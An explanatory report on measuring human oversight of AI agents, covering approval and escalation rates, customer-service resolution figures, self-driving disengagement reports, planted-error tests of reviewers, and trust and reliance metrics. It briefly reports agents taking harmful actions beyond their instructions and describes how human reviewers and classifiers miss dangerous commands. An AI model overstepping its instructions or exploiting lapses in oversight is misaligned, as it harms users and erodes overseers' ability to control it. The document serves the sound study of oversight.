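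Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The 97% approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the actions were safe. Anthropic suspects that many users were clicking without reading, and its tests with planted dangerous commands support this. The rejected plans show that the same users do object when a question seems worth reading, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

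Many actions never triggered a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests, and about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without one.

From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans used "auto mode" by default, in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. A company that compared its July and September logs would therefore see approvals drop sharply, even if the agent's work and people's attention had not changed. The remaining requests would also differ in kind, since the agent now tends to ask after the classifier has blocked something. Approval rates from before and after the change are not comparable, and a team should record the permission mode alongside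 every count. The classifier's blocks are also worth counting, but separately, because no person made them.

Anthropic's studies and the Stanford dataset mostly cover people using agents interactively. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, where the agent runs with nobody present, from its study of expertise, but described it as a substantial share of activity. A low intervention rate would be expected in such use because nobody is there to intervene.

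### Whether the agent escalates the right cases

When nobody is watching, the agent's own escalations matter more. A team can measure their quality with precision, the share of escalated cases that needed escalating, and recall, the share of cases needing escalation that the agent escalated.

In the refund example, the agent passed 150 of the 1,000 requests to staff. Suppose that it would have got 100 of these wrong had it continued alone. It also closed 160 requests wrongly without asking anyone. (The 50 customers who gave up are left out here, because nobody knows how their requests would have ended.)

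| | Wrong if the agent acts alone | Right if the agent acts alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to staff | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Closed by the agent | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 690 | 950 |

precision = 100 / 150 = 67%

recall = 100 / (100 + 160) = 38%

The agent is much better than chance at choosing which cases to escalate, since random selection would have had a precision of 260 / 950, or 27%. But it still missed most of the cases it should have escalated. You can't infer either result from the 15% escalation rate alone.

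If the shop hides the option to speak to a person, as in the earlier version of this example, the agent passes on only 50 cases. It wrongly closes 80 of the 100 cases it would previously have passed on, so only 20 of the 50 it still passes on needed help. The escalation rate falls to 5%, precision to 40% and recall to 8%.

How often an agent should escalate depends on the cost of a handoff and the cost of an error. If a handoff costs $4 of staff time and a wrong refund costs $10 to repair, the agent should escalate whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being wrong, assuming staff then get the case right. At those prices, the 150 handoffs cost $600 and saved $1,000 in repairs. An agent that moves larger sums should escalate at a much lower chance of error.

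The 100 is a counterfactual, because the agent never finished those cases. The team can estimate it with sandboxed completion. It saves the conversation and the databases as they were at the handoff and loads them into a test copy, where no action can reach a customer or a bank. It then removes the agent's option to escalate, lets it finish, and grades the result with the same check as any other refund. The team runs each case several times and counts a case that goes wrong in three runs out of five as 0.6 of an error.

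The method requires a simulated customer for the rest of the conversation, who may be easier or harder to deal with than the real one. An agent that can't escalate may also take risks it would normally avoid. Cases that the shop's policy reserves for staff don't belong in the test, because handing them off was correct even if the agent could have resolved them.

The team can estimate precision without completing every case. If it tested a random 60 of the 150 handoffs and 40 went wrong, precision would be 67%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Estimating recall also requires an audit of the closed cases, because they contain the 160 errors that the agent did not hand off.

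Customers can be poorly served even when an agent escalates correctly. Jia (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, reports a randomised experiment in customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Some workers supervised an agent that handled the chats suited to it, while a control group answered all chats themselves. The agent shortened the average chat and hardly changed how often customers had to try again, but ratings for the chats it could handle fell substantially.

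When the system handed a chat to a worker because the problem was beyond the agent's ability, the worker's intervention preserved the quality of service. Intervention was less effective when the system escalated because the customer was frustrated. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find information or offer solutions. Workers put in more effort when they entered the conversation early.

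The workers who supervised the agent were chosen at random, but the chats that escalated and the timing of escalation were not, so the comparison between kinds of escalation is less reliable than the overall result. Frustrated customers may be harder to satisfy no matter who helps them. Still, a team that reports precision and recall should also report how long the customer had waited before the handoff and whether staff then solved the problem.

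### Resolution rates in customer service

Customer-service vendors tend to advertise the absence of intervention. Intercom counts both confirmed and assumed resolutions (those in which the customer simply left), while other operators may count closed requests or the absence of a handoff. If 300 of the shop's customers had confirmed their answer, the same 1,000 requests would give very different rates:

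| Definition of a resolution | Requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed the answer | 300 | 30% |
| Auditor found the outcome correct | 640 | 64% |
| Agent closed the request | 800 | 80% |
| Customer confirmed, or left without asking for more | 850 | 85% |
| Nobody passed the request to staff | 850 | 85% |

The last two figures include the 50 customers who gave up.

Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 teams that use Fin and says the rate has risen every month even as Fin takes on more complex questions. Without the split between confirmed and assumed resolutions, a buyer can't tell how much of the 67% comes from customers who stopped replying. The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. An agent that took part in 70% of a company's conversations and resolved 67% of those would have resolved 47% of the total.

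In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, a customer describes checking the "resolved" label by hand. Fin had taken part in 40 tickets over four weeks, and its reports marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved. The customer judged that 9 of the 16 were not solved at all, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5% (the post itself gives 12.5%). This is a tiny sample from an annoyed customer, so it can't show how often the label is wrong in general, but it does show that a company can check its own figure with little work.

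Another customer, described in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), had a wide gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions, usually on complex or personal queries. The post proposes that Fin follow up once more and then pass the conversation to staff if the user still doesn't reply. This would lower the resolution rate and raise the escalation rate, but the company would have a better idea of which problems it had solved.

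### Disengagements in self-driving cars

California has tried using an intervention rate to track the progress of self-driving cars. From 2014, state rules required companies testing the cars on public roads to report "disengagements", in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year, along with the miles driven. The last reports cover more than nine million miles, from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

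The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, though journalists and investors could use them to rank companies by miles per disengagement. Companies tested on different roads and in different conditions. They also had no common standard for when a driver should take over, and Claims Journal (2020) reported a call for policymakers to set one. A company that tests in central San Francisco and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements per mile than one that tests on quiet motorways and tells its drivers to wait, even if the first company's cars are better. The first company could also improve its figure by asking its drivers to be less careful.

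The reports also left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as driving under a deployment permit. If a company moved its best cars from testing into commercial service, their miles would have dropped out of the calculation.

Companies described the causes in their own words. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that Waymo's early reports often gave the cause as "perception discrepancies", a term the company explained only after the DMV demanded more detail. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) still used these descriptions to draw up a first classification of causes.

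California dropped disengagement counts in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explained an earlier draft that still asked companies applying for driverless permits to count their disengagements. Companies and other commenters then argued for a narrower measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV agreed that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

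The replacement counts only takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must give the number of such failures, and what contributed to each, when they apply for a driverless permit. The California DMV's adopted text also requires monthly reports on three things, starting 120 days after the rules took effect:

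- the miles each car drove in autonomous mode;
- every case in which a driverless car became immobilised, including how many minutes it stood still before a person drove it and what people did to move it;
- every occasion on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour when the car braked harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 metres per second of speed.

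The new failure count removes many takeovers that reflected only a driver's caution, but the company must still judge whether a takeover followed a failure. The count may also miss some errors made while all the car's equipment is working, such as misjudging a gap, even if the driver's takeover prevented a crash.

The braking rule depends much less on anyone's judgement, because the car's instruments record whether it crossed the threshold. Operators of software agents can similarly count events that don't depend on a supervisor noticing them, such as refunds larger than the purchase price or payments sent twice.

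## How many errors human review catches

Many agents ask a person to approve an action before taking it. The log shows how often people agreed, but not how many harmful actions they caught. Suppose a log holds 1,000 of these permission prompts, 30 of the proposed actions would have done harm, and the reviewer rejected 30 prompts. An attentive reviewer might have rejected exactly the 30 harmful actions, while a careless one might have rejected four harmful actions and 26 harmless ones.

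| | Attentive reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 30 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 0 of 970 | 26 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 13% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2.7% |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. The approval rate combines the two and depends mostly on how many of the actions were harmless.

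A change in the approval rate is as ambiguous as a change in the intervention rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they accepted 97%. The increase could mean that the agent improved or that users read the prompts less carefully, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why both rates matter

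A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the catch rate is meaningless without the false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". It combines the two rates with formulas from signal detection theory:

sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

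criterion: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting, and a higher value means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

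The careless reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.82 and a criterion of 1.52. If the criterion fell to 0.41 and sensitivity stayed the same, that reviewer would catch half of the harmful actions but also reject about 200 harmless ones. Telling reviewers to be stricter can therefore raise the catch rate without making them better at recognising harm.

### Planting known errors

A team can rarely calculate a catch rate from ordinary logs, because nobody has labelled the harmful actions that reviewers approved. A planted-error test avoids this problem. The team prepares some harmful actions and some harmless ones that look unusual, adds them to the reviewer's normal queue without identifying them, and makes sure that approving them has no effect.

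Airports already test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, a practice many countries require (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A screener who spots a fake weapon learns immediately that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

If reviewers stop 20 of 50 planted actions, their catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The team can then estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If the same reviewers stopped 12 real harmful actions that month, there were probably about 30 in total (12 / 0.40), and about 18 went through. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the airport images look unrealistic, and images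 that look fake could make screeners seem better than they are.

Planting too many errors also changes the behaviour being measured. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, where one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 planted Ts with feedback to 250 ordinary displays, the students also found more of the ordinary Ts. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was largest for the kind the researchers planted most often. A company that plants many wrong refunds may therefore measure reviewers who are more alert than usual, and learn little about how well they notice a privacy breach.

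### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points) stopped it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

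This decline is usually called approval fatigue. The more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect it to the argument, made in automation research since the 1980s, that operators become worse at intervening as systems require less intervention. But fatigue explains only part of Anthropic's result, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Showing people fewer prompts would not be enough if they read the remaining ones no more carefully.

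The decline may be smaller than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. One command per tester is also too few to show whether some reviewers catch more than others. The overall result would be the same whether every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing or about one in seven always noticed and the rest never did. In the second case, a company could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well.

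The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Some may have noticed the command and approved it anyway, assuming it could do no harm in a test environment. Developers protecting their own files would probably do better, though the study can't show by how much.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it was arguing for making auto mode the default. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers, so the comparison is incomplete. Its earlier article reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted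 that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't rely on an artificial task, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and a model graded the harm.

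Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to permission prompts. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how much they approve.

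### A browser game and a laboratory study

People catch far more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Across 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, players caught about two thirds of the threats, roughly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught.

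The game made threats easier to catch because players knew to look for them and about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a developer would meet at work. Some players also scored well by blocking nearly everything. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The players were self-selected, and the game's author describes it as "not an academic study". The game's two-thirds figure probably reflects what willing people can do for a few minutes when threats are common.

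In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished work instead of single commands. They gave 36 people short Python tasks and a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a planted defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a catch rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants.

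Most participants did try to check the code:

| What happened | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Participant checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| That check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Participant then fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code, accounted for the most missed defects. A team that counted opening the file or running a test as review would have recorded a review in nearly every case.

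Asking participants how sure they were would not have helped identify the defects they missed, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of them. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone to repairing it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence that attention fades quickly once an agent appears to be working again.

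### Rare errors

In vigilance experiments, people watch for rare signals. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), detection falls as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Many of these experiments showed the signals only briefly, unlike medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A permission prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer responds, as an X-ray image does, so medical screening is the closer comparison.

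In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones in the ordinary work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. With these added, about 1% of the cases showed cancer. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

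| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 70% | 88% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The laboratory setting of the second session could account for some of the gap, but the experts missed more when they were doing their real job.

When targets are rare, people seem to become less willing to report them rather than less able to recognise them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. The shift was also larger when people were told after every decision whether they had been right, feedback that reviewers of agents seldom get.

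The same thing may have happened to Anthropic's testers, but we can't tell without their false-alarm rate. Long sessions may have made them worse at recognising dangerous commands, or only less inclined to stop them. Training or better information might help with the first problem, and occasional planted errors with the second.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected if both reviewers miss the same errors. If each catches 40% of errors and they miss errors independently, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6²). But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same rare events tend to make the same mistakes. If the two reviewers always missed the same errors, together they would still catch only 40%.

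### Where to ask for review

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests asking users to review the agent's plan rather than each command. Users know best what they want, but they may not know what a particular command will do. However, a rejected plan didn't necessarily contain an error, and Anthropic has not reported a test of whether users catch errors planted in plans.

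Permission prompts also tend to give people little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts could show whether an action can be undone.

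A better display alone may not help reviewers catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the answers whose errors they missed. A moderate gain in accuracy might not show up in a study that small. An agent also may not follow a plan that a person has approved, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers often assume it will.

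A team can give people fewer and more consequential decisions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a month, of which 10 are harmful. A person who spends five seconds on each will work for about 14 hours and, at the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, stop one or two. Now suppose an automatic check lets routine requests through and sends 100 to the reviewer, including nine of the harmful ones. Five minutes on each takes just over eight hours. If the reviewer catches 60% of the nine (an invented figure), about five harmful actions are stopped, and the overall catch rate is

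share sent to the reviewer × reviewer's catch rate = 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

Harmful requests would also make up 9% of the requests the reviewer sees instead of 0.1%, which should reduce the effect of rarity. The team would have to plant errors at both stages, because a reviewer can't catch anything the automatic check lets through. Even with auto mode as its default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

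## Measuring user trust and appropriate reliance

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may trust the agent, or may be busy, bored or unable to judge the request. These cases look the same in an approval log, which records what people did but not what they believed. Researchers therefore measure trust separately from reliance, and compare both with how good the agent is.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

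Trust is an attitude. The most widely used definition comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*: a person trusts an agent if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's answer, handing it a task or skipping a check. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely how well it does the work and keeps to the rules. (The Wajo study's "trust rate", which counts violations, measures trustworthiness.)

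Users' trust in an agent often does not match their reliance on it. An employee may distrust an agent but accept its answers because there is no time to do anything else. Another may trust it but still do the work by hand because they would be held responsible for a mistake.

Appropriate reliance, which means relying on an agent when it is right and not when it is wrong, is a better goal than maximum trust. Lee and See describe two ways reliance goes wrong: misuse, which is relying on a system when you shouldn't, and disuse, which is rejecting a system that could have helped. Raising users' trust tends to reduce disuse but increase misuse. An operator could also raise trust just by making the agent sound more confident, which would hurt users of the worst agents most.

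Trust still matters because most agents are too complex to understand completely, and Lee and See point out that trust guides reliance on such systems.

### Trust questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. The most common one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. The original scoring treats distrust as the opposite of trust. The researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and averages all 12.

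Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The average scores were:

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
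|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, unsafe driving | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The scale clearly separates good systems from bad ones, but the results did not support combining trust and distrust into a single score. Jian and colleagues had found an almost perfect negative correlation between the two (about −0.95), whereas in this study it was −0.70. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust also fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. The two-factor model still missed one of the usual standards. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.103, compared with 0.157 for the one-factor model.

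Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate averages for the trust and distrust statements, without reverse-scoring either set. A single score can hide a large difference between users. Suppose one user averages 5.0 on both sets, and another averages 3.0 on trust and 2.2 on distrust. Both get 4.17 under the original scoring. The first may have learned that the agent is good at some tasks and bad at others, while the second may hardly have formed an opinion.

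The case for two factors isn't settled. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread negatively worded statements or answer them carelessly, which can produce a second factor whatever the topic. Their participants also watched other people's interactions and had nothing at stake, although trust by definition requires some vulnerability.

Other questionnaires divide trust differently. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, some about whether the user understands the system and some about how well it performs, and each group is averaged separately. The Trust Scale for the AI Context, by Hoffman and colleagues, has eight statements on a five-point scale, including one about being wary of the tool. Scharowski and colleagues also tested this scale but reported the results separately. Whichever scale a team chooses, it should keep the wording fixed.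 More than half of publications adapt the questionnaire they use, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, and few then check that it still works.

Questions about trust also need to name whom or what the person is trusting. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with an adviser in a simulation. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of those an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The adviser's mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but catching them did not raise trust in the AI. A trust score is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent contributed to the result.

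### Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance

Behavioural measures avoid the problems of questionnaires, but the simplest ones don't take into account whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people switched to its answer. Other simple measures count how often people delegate a task or check the result.

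Suppose the shop's agent recommends granting or refusing each of 100 refund claims, and an employee makes the final decision. The agent is correct on 80 claims. The employee accepts 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee accepts | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Employee rejects | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

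agreement = 91 / 100 = 91%

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations = 15 / 20 = 75%

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations = 4 / 80 = 5%

The employee accepted three quarters of the agent's mistakes, which may not be obvious from 91% agreement with an agent that is right 80% of the time. In the terms used for human review, the catch rate is 25% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The employee has some ability to spot mistakes, since someone who accepted 91% of recommendations at random would have an over-reliance of 91%, not 75%. But the final decisions are right in 76 + 5 = 81 cases, only one more than if the shop had let the agent decide alone.

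The over-reliance figure is also much less certain than the agreement figure, because it comes from only 20 cases. Its margin of error is about 19 percentage points. As an agent improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, which makes over-reliance harder to measure, so a team may have to plant errors.

### Whether the agent changed the decision

An employee who accepts an agent's wrong recommendation counts as over-relying on it, but might have made the same mistake alone. To find out whether the agent influenced the decision, researchers ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

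Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures for this design in 2023. Both leave out the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the cases to count, which give:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

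relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Two employees can have the same agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance as in the example above and still differ on these measures:

| | Employee A | Employee B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, agent right | 20 | 20 |
| Changed to the agent's answer | 16 | 16 |
| RAIR | 80% | 80% |
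| First answer right, agent wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Kept own answer | 5 | 5 |
| RSR | 63% | 31% |

A and B each accepted 15 wrong recommendations. A would have made 12 of those mistakes without the agent, so A probably needs training in the refund policy. B gave up a correct answer in 11 of the 15 cases, which suggests that B defers too readily to the agent.

These measures are difficult to use on a deployed agent, because people delegate a task to avoid working out the answer themselves. Asking employees to write down an answer first may also make them rely on the agent more appropriately than usual. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. A team could ask for first answers on a small random sample of cases and treat the results as a favourable estimate.

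High over-reliance isn't always a mistake. When A and the agent disagree, the agent is right in 20 of 28 cases. If A knew nothing about a claim beyond the two answers, the best policy would be to always follow the agent, which would give 80% accuracy and 100% over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds on this idea by comparing people's results with the best they could have achieved by combining their own predictions with the AI's recommendations. By that standard, A is doing slightly better than the two answers alone allow. Telling A to be more sceptical could make A's decisions worse, unless A also got better information about which recommendations were wrong.

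### Trust in an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an agent that drafts a plan and then carries it out one step at a time. Each of the 248 participants went through six simulated tasks, such as buying currency, paying off a credit card and booking a flight. About half could edit the plan before the agent started and, independently, about half could approve or change each action.

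For each errand, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues scored this answer for calibration:

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusted a plan rated 5 out of 5, or distrusted a plan with a lower rating; otherwise 0

The average was 0.50. Three of the agent's six plans were correct and three were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored 0.50. The participants nearly did that. Among those who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the correct plans and about 87% trusted the flawed ones.

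Involving people more did not improve their calibration, and it had mixed effects on task success. In the currency errand, the plan wrongly combined two transactions into one step. The agent never succeeded when people couldn't edit the plan, and it succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could. In an alarm-setting errand, where the plan was already correct, letting people edit it reduced the success rate from about 92% to 78%. Letting people approve or change the agent's actions raised the success rate for a trip to Japan from about 5% to 23%, mostly because they corrected its choice of itinerary.

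The calibration score also depends on what He and colleagues compare trust with. The credit card plan had a rating of 3, yet the agent carried it out successfully without help 78% of the time. A participant who trusted that plan to give a correct outcome was usually right but scored 0. The trip plan had a rating of 5, but the agent alone succeeded 6% of the time, and a participant who trusted that plan scored 1. The researchers also compared trust in the execution with the actual result, which is the fairer test. The average score was then 0.64, and again involvement made no significant difference.

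People with more experience using automatic assistants reported more trust in the agent, but their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated (a correlation of −0.20). The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. A newer agent's plans would probably be at least as convincing, and there's no obvious reason people would find the flawed ones easier to recognise.

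### How beliefs carry over between tasks

General-purpose agents make it harder for users to calibrate their trust, because the same agent may be excellent at one task and poor at another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 people using a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants completed ten rounds of each task. In each round, they either answered the question themselves or delegated it to the assistant, then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

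People delegated more when they thought the assistant was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Their estimates moved in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Biswas and colleagues calculated the ideal change from Bayes' rule:

change in estimate = (result − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the number of answers that the person's initial opinion is worth. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70% and an n₀ of 9, and the first answer is wrong. The estimate should change by (0 − 0.70) / 10, a fall of 7 points. At the average rate in the study, it would fall by less than 4.

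Opinions also carried over from one task to the next. If a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict, since participants knew they were using the same assistant, and its performance on one task is some evidence of its general quality. But that evidence was misleading here, as it often will be for a real agent that writes excellent emails but miscalculates refunds. A team should therefore ask about trust separately for each kind of task.

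Real users probably adjust more slowly than these participants, who saw the right answer after every round. Someone who delegates a booking or a refund rarely gets that feedback.

### How giving feedback changes perceived accuracy

Correcting an AI system might make people trust it more, because they have some control over it, or less, because they spend longer looking at its mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In each, the system's accuracy stayed at 80% over three rounds, whatever feedback people gave.

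In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that detected faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes drawn around the faces. In the other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, the system decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer-science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. Some participants could change the highlighted words, some only corrected the decision and rated the words, and some reviewed the results with no suggestion that doing so would affect the system.

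| Experiment | Perceived accuracy over three rounds | Effect of more detailed feedback on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Fell | Not significant |
| Textbooks, online workers | Rose | Not significant |
| Textbooks, students | Rose | Not significant |

In the face experiment, feedback had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered both when there was an objectively correct answer. The one significant difference was that people who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. An earlier study by the same group did find lower trust, but the new experiment reused part of its data, so the two aren't independent.

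The changes over time are better established. People thought one system was getting worse and the other better, although neither had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that this is because one task was more subjective. A missed face is plainly an error, while people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most. That could be right, but the experiments also differed in material and difficulty. Either way, a team can't conclude that its agent has improved just because users say it has.

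### The shortage of field data

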